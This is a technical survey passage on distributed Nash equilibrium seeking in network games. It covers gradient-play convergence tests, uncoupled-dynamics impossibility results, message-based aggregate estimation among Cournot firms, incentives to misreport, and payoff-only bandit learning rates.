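A game can fail these tests and still have a single equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar model a race between two contestants whose efforts lie between 1 and 5. Each responds to a rival's effort z with effort 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5, so a contestant tries harder against a moderate rival and reduces effort against a strong one. The test guarantees a single equilibrium for γ below 0.2, but the equilibrium remains unique up to γ ≈ 0.487. Above that, two more appear in which one contestant works hard and the other does little.

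### Stronger links in the three-agent example

Raising the coupling in the three-agent example above 0.25 separates the tests from one another and eventually stops gradient play from converging.

| Coupling | μ | L | Steps the bound allows | Infinity-norm test | Distance multiplier at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.646 | 1.354 | below 0.706 | passes | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 1.707 | below 0.201 | fails | 0.85 |
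| 0.8 | none | 2.131 | none | fails | 1.07 in the worst direction |

At a coupling of 0.5, agent 2's neighbours have a combined influence of 0.5·2 = 1, equal to its own curvature, so the infinity-norm test just fails. The spectral test passes because 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.71 is below 1. The equilibrium is (3, 4, 3), and gradient play reaches it at τ = 0.5, well above the step size the bound allows.

At 0.8, the spectral test gives 1 − 0.8·√2 ≈ −0.13. The example still has exactly one Nash equilibrium, at about (−6.43, −9.29, −6.43). But if all three agents raise their strategies slightly above it, each one's increase leads the others to raise theirs further. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the strategies grow without limit, and smaller steps only slow the growth.

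Limits on strategies can restore convergence. If each agent's strategy must stay between 0 and 10, strategies that start at zero rise until agent 2 reaches its limit of 10, and they settle at (9, 10, 9), the only equilibrium under these limits. If the lower limit is −20 instead, there are three equilibria: (9, 10, 9), (−15, −20, −15) and the original equilibrium, which lies between them. Almost all play that starts near the original equilibrium moves away from it.

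### Choosing a step size without seeing the network

The step size in the proof depends on μ and L, and no agent senses either constant.

If agent 2 in the example has nine neighbours instead of two, with the coupling still at 0.25, the spectral norm rises from √2 to 3, μ falls to 0.25, and the bound on the step size falls from 0.706 to 0.163. With seventeen neighbours, 0.25·√17 exceeds 1 and unconstrained play diverges at any step size. Agent 1 has the same cost and the same single neighbour in all these games, so it could notice the difference only from how its aggregate behaves during play.

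Row sums can sometimes replace this global knowledge. The convergence theorems of Parise and Ozdaglar under the infinity-norm test concern best-response play, but a similar argument works for gradient play with linear quadratic costs. Let q_i be agent i's own curvature, k_i the size of its reaction to its aggregate, and r_i the total weight of its neighbours. Let e be the largest distance of any agent from its equilibrium strategy. If agent i uses a step size τ_i of at most 1/q_i, the step shrinks its own error by the factor 1 − τ_i q_i. Its neighbours' errors add at most τ_i k_i r_i e. Its new error is therefore at most

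(1 − τ_i(q_i − k_i r_i)) · e

If q_i > k_i r_i for every agent, the largest error shrinks each round. Each agent can then choose its step size from its own curvature, and the step sizes can differ. In the original three-agent example with τ = 0.5, this argument guarantees that the largest error falls to at most 0.75 times its previous value each round, and it allows steps up to 1.

This argument also covers games that are not monotone. Suppose one agent, the leader, influences 100 followers, each with the gradient s_i − 1 − 0.5·s_1, and nobody influences the leader. If the followers are at equilibrium and the leader is off by 1, a step of τ = 0.5 halves the leader's error and gives each follower an error of 0.25. The whole profile's distance to equilibrium rises from 1 to about 2.55, while the largest individual error falls to 0.5. Play converges, but a proof based on the total distance would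 fail in the first round.

An agent can run this rule without knowing r_i, but it cannot tell whether the guarantee applies. Sensing z_i does not reveal the weights behind it, and the other agents must meet the condition too. If each aggregate is a weighted average, then r_i = 1 and the condition becomes q_i > k_i, which each agent can check from its own cost function.

The step sizes can also shrink over time. Al Taha and colleagues require positive step sizes with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, such as τ = 1/k in round k. They use these steps to handle randomly changing networks, but the same conditions work in a fixed, strongly monotone game. The steps eventually fall below 2μ/L², whatever μ and L are, and their infinite sum keeps the agents from stopping short of equilibrium.

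Diminishing steps can converge very slowly. In the original example, steps of 1/k take about 300 rounds to cut the distance to a hundredth, compared with 12 rounds at τ = 0.5. At a coupling of 0.5, they take nearly three million rounds, compared with 30. Diminishing steps remove the need to know μ, but μ must still be positive, and the unconstrained game with coupling 0.8 still diverges.

### Cycling in zero-sum games

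When μ is zero, small steps may no longer be enough. Let agent 1 have the cost s_1s_2 and agent 2 the cost −s_1s_2, so one's gain is the other's loss. The gradients are s_2 and −s_1, and the equilibrium is (0, 0). The stacked gradient is always perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so each round moves the agents sideways and multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + τ²). With τ = 0.5, play spirals outwards from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 1) and (0.25, 1.375). If the steps diminish as above, the spiral approaches a circle and the agents go round it forever.

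Xue and Bailey (2026), in *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games*, reduce a class of network games to such two-agent games. Each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from interactions with individual neighbours, and the two agents' payoffs from each interaction sum to zero. A rotation of the coordinates splits any such network game into independent two-agent games of different strengths, the largest of which is the spectral norm of the matrix M of all interactions. An update rule of the kind they study converges on the network if it converges on each of these two-agent games.

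| Update rule | Result in network zero-sum games |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient play | Diverges from some starting profile at every step size, unless there are no interactions |
| Optimistic gradient play | Converges if τ is below 1/(√3·‖M‖₂) |
| Implicit midpoint rule | Stays bounded at every step size, and its average over time converges |

Optimistic gradient play uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, in effect predicting that the gradient will change by the same amount again. An agent that senses its aggregate can follow this rule by remembering its previous gradient, though the safe step size again depends on the whole network. When strategies are single numbers, ‖M‖₂ is at most the largest total influence on any agent, so row sums give a safe step size here too. The implicit midpoint rule is harder to carry out locally because it uses the gradient at the midpoint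 of the old and new profiles, which an agent cannot compute until it knows its neighbours' next strategies.

The result on simultaneous play assumes that strategies are unconstrained and that each agent's cost has no curvature in its own strategy. If each agent's cost in the two-agent game also included ½s_i², then μ would be 1 and gradient play would converge with step sizes below 1. Xue and Bailey also assume that all agents follow the same rule, apart from fixed differences in step size, and their theorem does not cover probabilities or other constrained strategies.

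Outside monotone games, gradient play can fail in worse ways than cycling. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, show that it avoids some Nash equilibria from almost every starting point. The middle equilibrium of the three-agent example with coupling 0.8 is one of these. They also show that gradient play can converge to profiles that are not equilibria. For example, suppose agent 1 has cost −¼s_1² + 2s_1s_2 and agent 2 has cost s_2² − 2s_1s_2. With small steps, play converges to (0, 0), although agent 1 could lower its cost there by moving in either direction. When agent 1 moves away from 0, agent 2 follows, which reverses the sign of agent 1's gradient and sends agent 1 back. Such a point requires a cost that is not convex in the agent's own strategy, so the standard assumptions for network games exclude it.

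### Can any uncoupled rule always work?

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no rule in a large class, called uncoupled rules, reaches equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on its own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of others. Gradient play with a sensed aggregate is uncoupled and uses even less information than the definition permits, so replacing it with a more sophisticated rule from this class would still not guarantee equilibrium in every game.

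The theorem has a precise scope:

- Time is continuous, and players adjust smoothly and without randomness.
- Adjustments depend on current strategies only, with no memory of earlier play.
- Convergence means that play always reaches the equilibrium and that small deviations from it die out exponentially.
- One rule must work for a whole family of games, which includes every game with payoffs close enough to those of a particular example.

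No uncoupled rule meets these conditions, even if each game has only one equilibrium. The theorem does not rule out that, for each game, some uncoupled rule works.

In one of their examples, two players each choose a point in a disk. This is a network game in which the local aggregate z_i is the other player's strategy. Near the centre, each player wants to match twice the other's choice, so its cost is ‖s_i − 2z_i‖². Further out, the target is also rotated, which makes the centre the only equilibrium. The game fails the test of Parise and Ozdaglar because, near the centre, the cost has own curvature 2 and a reaction to the aggregate of 4.

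The proof compares two games from the family that player 1 cannot tell apart. In the first, player 1 is playing its best response to player 2's current choice. In the second, player 2 wants to stay at that choice whatever player 1 does, so the current profile is the equilibrium. Player 1 must therefore stay at its best response in both games and return to it after a small deviation. The same argument applies to player 2. In the first game, each player is therefore drawn towards twice the other's choice, which drives both away from the centre.

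Their other example has three players with two actions each, where each player wants to choose a different action from the next player. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability one half. If one player's payoffs change slightly, another player must change their probabilities to restore equilibrium, but has no way of knowing this.

The theorem is consistent with the convergence of gradient play in strongly monotone games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules work for special families, such as two-person zero-sum games and two-person potential games, because knowing that a game belongs to such a family gives a player information about the other's payoffs. Knowing that a game is strongly monotone likewise gives information about the other players' payoffs. The agents do not sense this property, and someone has to know that it holds before relying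 on their local rule.

Later work relaxes the conditions one at a time. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, allow random experimentation and show that remembering the last two periods is then enough to reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, if one exists. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, survey other responses to the impossibility result, including finite-memory procedures that bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game. These procedures search by trial and error rather than by following a gradient. The same paper extends the impossibility result to players whose strategies are quantum states. In that setting, memoryless rules fail on a family of just four games, a few bits of memory are enough for any finite family, and no finite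 memory is enough for a certain continuous family.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, instead use a weaker form of stability for equilibria at which players randomise. Play that starts near the equilibrium must stay near it but need not converge to it. Under a local condition on the game, players who make small moves towards a slightly randomised best response can approach such an equilibrium, with an error that falls as 1/√T in the number of rounds T.

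Players can also store memory in extra variables that they update alongside their strategies. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) study finite games in which players randomise over all their actions at equilibrium. Ordinary gradient play never converges reliably to such an equilibrium. For every isolated equilibrium of this kind, some rule with extra variables converges to it from nearby profiles, but every such rule fails in some game. One of the rules extrapolates the recent trend in payoffs, and in discrete time it can reduce to the correction used in optimistic gradient play. Some equilibria are reachable only if the extra variables are unstable, which Toonsi and Shamma consider an unsuitable model of learning.

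In a later paper, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) construct two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium. In one game, each player's payoff depends on the next player in a ring. In the other, players 1 and 4 affect each other, as do players 2 and 3. Toonsi and Shamma prove that no smooth uncoupled rule, however many extra variables it has, can make nearby play converge exponentially to the equilibrium in both games. Because each player's payoff matrix is the same in both games, a player would have to know who affects whom to choose a rule that works.

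## What if the aggregate must be estimated from neighbours' messages?

An agent that cannot sense its aggregate still has to put some number into its gradient. In an aggregative game everyone needs the same number, and agents can build it up by exchanging messages. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag, in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, worked out the standard method. Each agent keeps an estimate v_i of the average strategy and begins by setting it equal to its own strategy. Every round then has three steps:

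1. The agent collects its neighbours' estimates and forms a weighted average that includes its own: v̂_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j.
2. It takes a gradient step as if N·v̂_i were the true total.
3. It adds the change in its own strategy to its estimate: v_i ← v̂_i + (new s_i − old s_i).

Neighbours here are the agents it can exchange messages with. It must also know N, to turn an average into a total.

Three Cournot firms compete in the market used earlier, where producing q costs 10q + ½q² and the price is 100 minus total output Q. Each firm's gradient is 2q + Q − 90, and at equilibrium each produces 18. Firm 2 exchanges messages with firms 1 and 3, which cannot message each other. Firms 1 and 3 give weight 2/3 to their own estimate and 1/3 to firm 2's, while firm 2 weights all three estimates equally. The step size is 0.1.

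| Firm | Output | Average after messages | Estimated total | Gradient | New output | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 42 | −24 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 60 | 6 | 17.4 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 78 | 48 | 25.2 | 21.2 |

The true total is 60, so firm 1's estimate is 18 too low and firm 3's is 18 too high. Firm 1 raises its output by 2.4, but would have raised it by only 0.6 if it had known the true total. The firms still reach the equilibrium, but they need 34 rounds to cut their distance from it to a hundredth, compared with 21 if each could see the total.

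### Why the estimates add up

The new estimates sum to 57, which is also the firms' new total output. The two sums match in every round if, for each agent j, the weights w_1j, w_2j, ..., w_Nj that the agents give to j's estimate sum to 1. They match at the start because each agent's first estimate is its own strategy. In each round, averaging leaves the sum of the estimates unchanged, and step 3 then changes that sum by exactly as much as the agents' moves change the total.

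The errors in the individual estimates therefore cancel out. Repeated averaging shrinks the differences between the estimates, and once they agree, each equals the true average.

For the same reason, an error in the sum never goes away. If firm 1 began with an estimate of 0 instead of 12, the firms would eventually agree on a total 12 below the true one, and each would produce 20.4 instead of 18.

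The weights that each agent applies must sum to 1, and so must the weights that all agents, including itself, apply to its estimate. Such weights are doubly stochastic. If each firm instead took a plain average of its own estimate and those it hears, firm 2 would count for too much because both of the others hear it. The firms' averages would be 15, 20 and 24, which sum to 59.

### Staying connected

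The message links may change from round to round. Koshal and colleagues require that, for some number B, the links used in any B consecutive rounds together connect all the agents. For example, firms 1 and 2 could talk on odd days and firms 2 and 3 on even days.

Suppose instead that firm 3 never has contact with the others, and that its production cost is 40q + ½q². The equilibrium outputs are now 21, 21 and 6. Without messages, firm 3's estimate of the average always equals its own output, so it behaves as if its rivals were like itself and settles at 12. Firms 1 and 2 likewise behave as if firm 3 were like them and settle at 18.

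Koshal and colleagues prove that strategies converge to the equilibrium under these further conditions:

- Allowed sets are closed, bounded and convex, and each cost is smooth and convex in the agent's own strategy.
- The stacked gradient is strictly monotone, meaning that (F(s) − F(t))·(s − t) is positive whenever s and t differ. This is weaker than strong monotonicity.
- Each gradient changes at a limited rate as the aggregate changes.
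- The weights are doubly stochastic, and an agent gives at least some fixed weight δ to itself and to everyone it hears from.
- Step sizes never increase, and they diminish as described earlier, for example as 1/k in round k.

Shrinking steps keep the estimates accurate. An estimate goes out of date because other agents move, and no agent can move further in one round than the step size times its largest possible gradient. As the steps shrink, averaging corrects the estimates faster than they go out of date. The proof guarantees that disagreement decays by a factor of (1 − δ/(4N²))^(1/B) per round. This bound is very conservative, since it gives 0.991 for the three firms, while the actual factor is 2/3. The proof gives no rate of convergence for the strategies themselves.

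### How much slower is it?

Koshal and colleagues simulated Cournot competition among 20 or 50 firms that produced and sold at ten locations. Costs and demand varied randomly between firms and locations. In every round they drew a new message network by linking each firm to one randomly chosen earlier firm, which gives the fewest links that can connect them all. For comparison, they ran the same games on a fixed network in which every firm heard every other and so had the true aggregate. They measured the largest error in any firm's production or sales as a share of the largest equilibrium quantity, and averaged it over 50 runs.

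| Firms | Iterations | Mean error, changing sparse network | Mean error, true aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.0000922 | 0.0000366 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.0000366 | 0.0000366 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.0838 | 0.0000623 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.00265 | 0.0000623 |

With 20 firms, relying on messages barely affected the final error. With 50 firms and 5,000 iterations, the mean error with messages was about 1,300 times as large as with the true aggregate. Its 90% confidence interval was 0.124 wide, which is more than the mean itself, so the runs must have differed a great deal. The complete network used for comparison had more links and also stayed fixed, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from having few links and how much from changing them. The errors with the true aggregate did not improve between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations, so they may reflect the accuracy of the reference equilibrium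 more than any remaining learning.

Another set of runs used gossip, in which one randomly chosen firm at a time contacts a neighbour. The two average their estimates and take a gradient step while the other firms wait. With 20 firms, the time they needed to agree on the aggregate to within 0.001 depended heavily on the shape of the network.

| Message network | Iterations to agree | Average updates per firm |
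|---|---|---|
| Cycle, where each firm has two neighbours | 48,818 | 4,882 |
| Grid | 17,950 | 1,795 |
| Wheel, with one firm linked to all others | 8,324 | 832 |
| Complete | 5,842 | 584 |

Koshal and colleagues conclude that having one well-informed neighbour helps more than having many links. On the wheel, most firms have few contacts, but the central firm takes part in exchanges throughout and passes information between the others, so they all depend on it. Larger cycles did much worse. With 50 firms and shrinking steps, the mean error after 100,000 iterations was still 0.763 on a cycle, compared with 0.00028 on a complete network.

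### When a shared total is not enough

The average strategy does not help in the three-agent example, where agent 1 needs s_2 and agent 2 needs s_1 + s_3. If each agent could receive messages directly from the agents that affect it, one exchange of strategies would give every agent its exact local aggregate. The difficulty arises when agents that affect one another cannot communicate directly. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can each exchange messages only with agent 3. Agent 2 can then learn about agent 1 only through agent 3, which has to keep track of s_1 even though s_1 does not appear in its own cost.

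Lacra Pavel and colleagues have studied methods in which every agent estimates the whole strategy profile. Romano and Pavel (2019), in *Dynamic NE Seeking for Multi-Integrator Networked Agents with Disturbance Rejection*, give the basic version in continuous time. Let x_j^i be agent i's estimate of agent j's strategy, and let the sums run over the agents k that exchange messages with agent i. Then

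rate of change of x_j^i = Σ_k (x_j^k − x_j^i), for every other agent j

rate of change of s_i = −∇_i J_i + Σ_k (x_i^k − s_i)

where agent i evaluates its gradient at its own estimates. The last term is odd at first sight, because it pulls an agent's actual strategy towards what its neighbours believe it to be. Its purpose is to make the messages cancel. If we add up the rates of change of everyone's value for agent j's strategy, each difference between two neighbours appears twice with opposite signs. Only agent j's gradient is left, so when all motion stops, that gradient must be zero. The remaining terms can then be zero only if all the estimates agree. *Distributed averaging integral Nash equilibrium seeking on networks* (2018) cites the same result for a connected two-way network: at rest, all agents hold the same profile, and it is a Nash equilibrium.

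For the motion to stop, Romano and Pavel rely on a condition from earlier work:

μ(λ_2 − θ) > θ²

Here θ is a Lipschitz constant for the stacked gradient that also holds when each agent evaluates its own entry at its own estimates. The algebraic connectivity, λ_2, measures how quickly averaging spreads through the message network. It is 1 for three agents on a line and 3 if all three can exchange messages with one another. In the three-agent example θ is at least 1.06, so the line network fails the condition for every μ. The agents still converge, because with these cost functions the sum of all squared errors falls at every moment. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a designer who wants the guarantee has to raise λ_2 by adding links or giving the messages more weight in the updates.

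Romano and Pavel also deal with physical disturbances, such as wind pushing a group of mobile robots. Each robot knows the kind of disturbance it faces but not its strength, and uses a running estimate to cancel it. The robots still reach the equilibrium.

### Fixed steps and one-way links

Shrinking step sizes make convergence slow, but fixed ones had seemed risky because agents that keep moving keep one another's estimates out of date. *Networked Aggregative Games with Linear Convergence* addresses this with two fixed step sizes. Each agent calculates where a gradient step of fixed size would take it, then moves only a fixed fraction β of the way there. As the agents approach equilibrium, their moves get smaller, so their estimates improve, which improves their next moves. The errors in both strategies and estimates are then bounded by a quantity that shrinks by a constant factor every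 round, which is the definition of linear convergence.

This guarantee requires more than the one for shrinking steps does. The stacked gradient must be strongly monotone, the gradients must be Lipschitz in both arguments, and the message network must be fixed, connected and two-way, with doubly stochastic weights. Both step sizes must also be small enough for the game and network, and again no single player can check whether they are.

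Doubly stochastic weights are hard to arrange when some messages travel in only one direction, as they can in sensor networks. In *A Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games on Directed Communication Graphs*, Arefizadeh and Nedić (2022) let the sender choose the weights. The method uses one account per agent, and every agent holds an entry in each account. The entries in an account always sum to the true total. In each round, every agent except j splits its entry in agent j's account between itself and the agents it can send to. Agent j keeps its own entry and adds whatever it receives, so the whole total gradually moves to it. This works on any fixed network where every agent can reach every other along one-way links, under the same conditions on costs and step sizes as the original method. However, each agent must keep as many entries as there are agents, and the proof gives no convergence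 rate.

In *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each receiver takes a plain average of the messages it hears. Plain averaging gives some agents too much weight. In the earlier example of three Cournot firms, firm 2 would have a long-run weight of 3/7 instead of 1/3. Each agent therefore estimates its own long-run weight from the same messages and divides its contributions by that weight. Agents may also exchange several rounds of messages before each gradient step.

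In strongly monotone games with small enough fixed steps, this method approaches the equilibrium at a linear rate but is only guaranteed to end up near it. Smaller steps and more messages per step tighten the bound on the remaining error. With steps of 1/(k+1)^r, where r is between ½ and 1, and enough messages per step, the method converges exactly, and the squared distance to the equilibrium falls at least as fast as 1/(k+1)^(2r−1). This rate can be slow, since at r = 0.75 a tenfold reduction in the bound takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

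### Short messages and unknown machinery

Sending a whole estimated profile every round can overload a slow channel. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Logarithmic Bit Rates over Digital Channels*, cut the messages to a few bits. Neighbours keep a copy of each agent's estimate, built from its past messages, and the agent sends only a rounded correction to that copy. All agents shrink the scale of the corrections by the same factor every round, so a few bits can describe ever finer differences. In one version, an agent corrects one entry of the profile per round, taking the entries in turn.

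Ren and colleagues prove linear convergence if the number of bits per message grows with the logarithm of the length of the profile, so doubling the number of agents adds about one bit. The best earlier method they compare with needs one bit for every entry. They assume that the stacked gradient is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, that a Lipschitz constant also holds when agents use estimates, and that the network is fixed, connected and two-way.

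One test of the method used 30 agents whose strategies were lists of five numbers, so the full profile had 150 entries. On one random network, agents that sent all 150 entries at full precision needed about 7,000 rounds and 67.2 million bits each. Agents that sent one two-bit correction per round needed 26,500 rounds, or 53,000 bits each. The paper's table gives 530,000 bits, ten times what its own entries imply, but the saving is more than a hundredfold either way. The method suits channels where bits are scarce, but it would be almost four times slower where each round takes a fixed time regardless of message length.

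A drone may know what position it wants without knowing exactly how its motors will respond to a command. In *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) design controllers for such agents from noisy recordings of past commands and movements, by solving a convex optimisation problem. The agents still estimate the whole profile through messages. The main result assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs, a single equilibrium, a connected two-way network and disturbances of a known kind. The paper extends it to some nonlinear agents if the disturbances are constant. The recordings replace a model of how each agent responds to commands, but each agent must still know its own cost function.

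### Why would a rival tell the truth?

All these methods assume that agents report what they believe, except for the part of Guo and colleagues' work that deals with malicious players. Gadjov and Pavel (2021), in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*, accept this assumption when agents share a goal, follow a central authority or use systems that make false messages impossible. Competing firms usually meet none of these conditions. Gadjov and Pavel write a truthful agent's problem as minimising its cost under the constraints that its estimates match its neighbours' messages and that its own messages match its estimates. A self-interested agent has a reason to drop the second constraint if that lowers its cost.

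In the example with three identical Cournot firms, a firm can profit by lying about its initial estimate. Suppose firm 1 starts with an estimate of 24 instead of 12 and then follows the rules, except that it subtracts 12 from the estimated total whenever it computes its own gradient. Errors in the sum never go away, so its rivals come to believe that total output is 12 higher than it is, and they reduce their own output.

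| | All honest | Firm 1 lies once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 18 | 20.4 |
| Each rival's output | 18 | 14.4 |
| Price | 46 | 50.8 |
| Firm 1's profit | 486 | 624 |
| Each rival's profit | 486 | 484 |

One false number raises firm 1's profit by 28%. If firm 1 started with 72, its rivals would stop producing and it would earn a monopoly profit of 1,350.

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents have a reason to communicate, because once the others play their equilibrium strategies, any agent that deviates incurs a higher cost. That argument holds the others' strategies fixed, whereas Firm 1 gains from lying because its lie changes the other firms' strategies.

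The rivals could notice that something was wrong, because their estimates imply a price of 38.8 but they sell at 50.8. Gadjov and Pavel note more generally that an agent whose actual cost differs from the cost implied by its estimates knows that it has received false information, but not who sent it. In this market the rivals would not need to find the liar, since they could infer total output from the price and ignore the messages. False messages do the most damage when agents have no such signal or receive it too late to use.

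Agents that cannot sense the aggregate may still be able to measure some of the strategies that make it up. Gadjov and Pavel add an observation graph, which shows whose strategies each agent can measure directly. For example, a drone might measure the positions of nearby drones and rely on radio for distant ones. Gadjov and Pavel's algorithm uses these observations to filter the messages, and it converges to the equilibrium despite lies, noise and jammed signals.

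But a few observations may not be enough. In one example, agent 1 observes agents 2 and 3, who both observe agent 4. If agents 2 and 3 send different reports about agent 4, agent 1 cannot tell which is false. A third witness would let agent 1 identify the false report if at most one of the three agents lies.

Guo and colleagues screen the senders instead. Each agent repeatedly receives a trust reading between 0 and 1 for each neighbour, for example from the characteristics of that neighbour's wireless signal. The readings must average more than ½ for legitimate neighbours and less than ½ for malicious ones. If a legitimate neighbour's readings average 0.6, the chance that the mean of 100 independent readings falls below ½ is at most 13.5%, by Hoeffding's inequality. After 500 readings it is below 1 in 20,000. The time needed to classify everyone correctly depends mainly on the pair of neighbours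 with the least informative readings, not on the number of players. Excluding a player can leave the others with starting values that no longer sum correctly, so the algorithm also includes a broadcast step to repair them.

This protects against intruders and saboteurs, whom Guo and colleagues model as sending arbitrary values with no aim. It is less clear that it would catch firm 1, because a genuine firm using its own transmitter could produce a trustworthy signal and still send a false number.

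Payments could remove the motive to lie. *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources* (2019) considers agents who report their own measurements, and it bases each agent's payment on the difference between agents' reports, which makes truthful reporting a Nash equilibrium. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) uses penalties to encourage honesty among competitors who pool information. With N players, honesty is an equilibrium if a constant that scales the penalty exceeds 1/(N−1)², which is ¼ for three players. Even honest players expect to pay some penalty because their data are noisy.

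Neither scheme was designed for network games, and both need someone to collect and pay out the money. Comparing reports also works best when agents have independent evidence about the same thing. Firm 1's rivals have no such evidence about its output unless they can observe the output or the price.

An agent can also mislead others through its strategy, even if its messages are honest. Some agents find their gradients by varying their strategies slightly and observing how their costs change. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024) studies players who know how a rival varies its strategy and use this to give the rival false beliefs. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (2025) applies the idea to competing firms, where a deceptive firm can distort its victim's picture of how the victim's own sales respond and shift the equilibrium in the deceiver's favour.

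## What if an agent sees only its payoff, or misreads the aggregate?

A seller that sees only its daily profit can still test small price changes to find out whether to charge more or less. Researchers call this payoff-only learning, or bandit learning, after slot machines, whose players learn only what each pull pays.

### Finding the gradient from costs alone

Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, study a method in which every agent does the following in each round:

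1. It keeps a base strategy s_i and draws a random direction u_i of length 1.
2. It plays s_i + δu_i, where δ is a small positive number.
3. It observes its cost Ĵ_i and estimates its gradient as ĝ_i = (n/δ) · Ĵ_i · u_i.
4. It takes a gradient step from s_i, with ĝ_i in place of the true gradient.

When strategies are single numbers, n is 1 and u_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose all three agents in the running example have a base strategy of 1 and δ is 0.1. Agent 2's true gradient is −0.5. If its neighbours stay at 1, agent 2's cost is −1.045 when it plays 1.1 and −0.945 when it plays 0.9. The formula turns these costs into gradient estimates of −10.45 and +9.45. Their average is exactly −0.5, but each is about twenty times too large in magnitude, and the sign is wrong half the time.

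The neighbours flip coins too, which changes agent 2's cost. Their flips are independent of agent 2's, so the effect cancels out on average.

On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed cost, which is the agent's cost averaged over small random moves by everyone. Bravo and colleagues show that this gradient differs from the true one by at most an amount proportional to δ, while the mean square of the estimate can grow as 1/δ². Halving δ therefore halves the bound on the bias but can quadruple the noise. With linear quadratic costs, the estimate has noise but no bias, because the gradient is linear and the random moves average out.

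The noise depends on the level of the cost as well as its slope. Adding a fixed cost of 10 would leave agent 2's gradient unchanged, but would change its two estimates to +89.55 and −90.55. An agent that senses its aggregate can ignore the fixed cost. A payoff-only agent can remove much of the noise by subtracting its usual cost before applying the formula, and this doesn't change the average estimate.

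Although comparing the costs of two strategies seems more natural, Bravo and colleagues use a single cost per estimate because the neighbours may move between the two trials. Suppose agent 2 plays 1.1 and then 0.9. If both neighbours do the same, its costs are −1.10 and −0.90, so the estimated slope is −1. If they do the opposite, both costs are −0.99 and the estimated slope is zero. A smaller δ doesn't help, because the neighbours' moves shrink along with agent 2's own.

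Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium*, also consider a version in which all agents play both their base and perturbed strategies in every round, and each agent uses the difference between its two costs. With coin flips, agent 2's estimates then lie between −1.0 and 0.1, whereas those from the one-cost formula range from −11.0 to 9.9. However, the agents must coordinate so that they all return to their base strategies at the same time.

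The table uses a small-noise approximation to estimate the number of rounds until the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the three agents' base strategies from equilibrium is 0.1. The agents start at 0 with δ = 0.1, and the two payoff-only methods use the fixed step size that suits them best.

| What the agents use | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Sensed aggregate, τ = 0.5 | 9 |
| Costs of base and perturbed strategies | about 320 |
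| Cost of the perturbed strategy only, nothing subtracted | about 180,000 |

### How fast can payoff-only play converge?

Bravo and colleagues prove that in strictly monotone games, play converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 if τ and δ both shrink to zero at suitable rates. As with other diminishing steps, the sum of τ over all rounds must be infinite. The sums of τδ and of τ²/δ² must be finite, which limits the accumulated bias and noise. Setting τ = 1/t and δ = 1/t^(1/3) in round t meets these conditions. An agent whose strategy is limited to a range must also keep its base strategy slightly inside the limits so that it can try both directions.

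They show that in strongly monotone games where each agent sees only its payoff, the expected squared distance to equilibrium falls at least as fast as 1/t^(1/3), provided that the step sizes start large enough. With noisy but unbiased gradients, it falls as 1/t. They suspected that the payoff-only rate could be improved.

Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021), in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, proved that the same algorithm achieves 1/t^(1/2). They treat the agents as playing the smoothed game, in which the estimates have no bias at all. When δ is small enough, the smoothed game is also strongly monotone, and its equilibrium is within a distance proportional to δ of the true one. After t rounds, the expected squared distance to the true equilibrium is then at most of the order of

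1/(δ²t) + δ²

where the first term comes from noise and the second from the shift in the equilibrium. Choosing δ = 1/t^(1/4) makes both terms 1/t^(1/2). The earlier analysis counted the bias anew at every step, which gives a second term of δ instead of δ², and the best balance is then 1/t^(1/3). The improved result requires one more assumption, that the derivatives of the gradients change at a limited rate.

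Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, reach the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that shapes its perturbations to fit inside the allowed set. They point out that no payoff-only method can achieve a better rate even for a single agent, so having other learners does not worsen the exponent. An agent using the algorithm also has a guarantee when its rivals behave unpredictably. Over T rounds, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight by an amount that grows only about as fast as √T.

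| Feedback in a strongly monotone game | Bound on squared distance after t rounds | Rounds needed to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|
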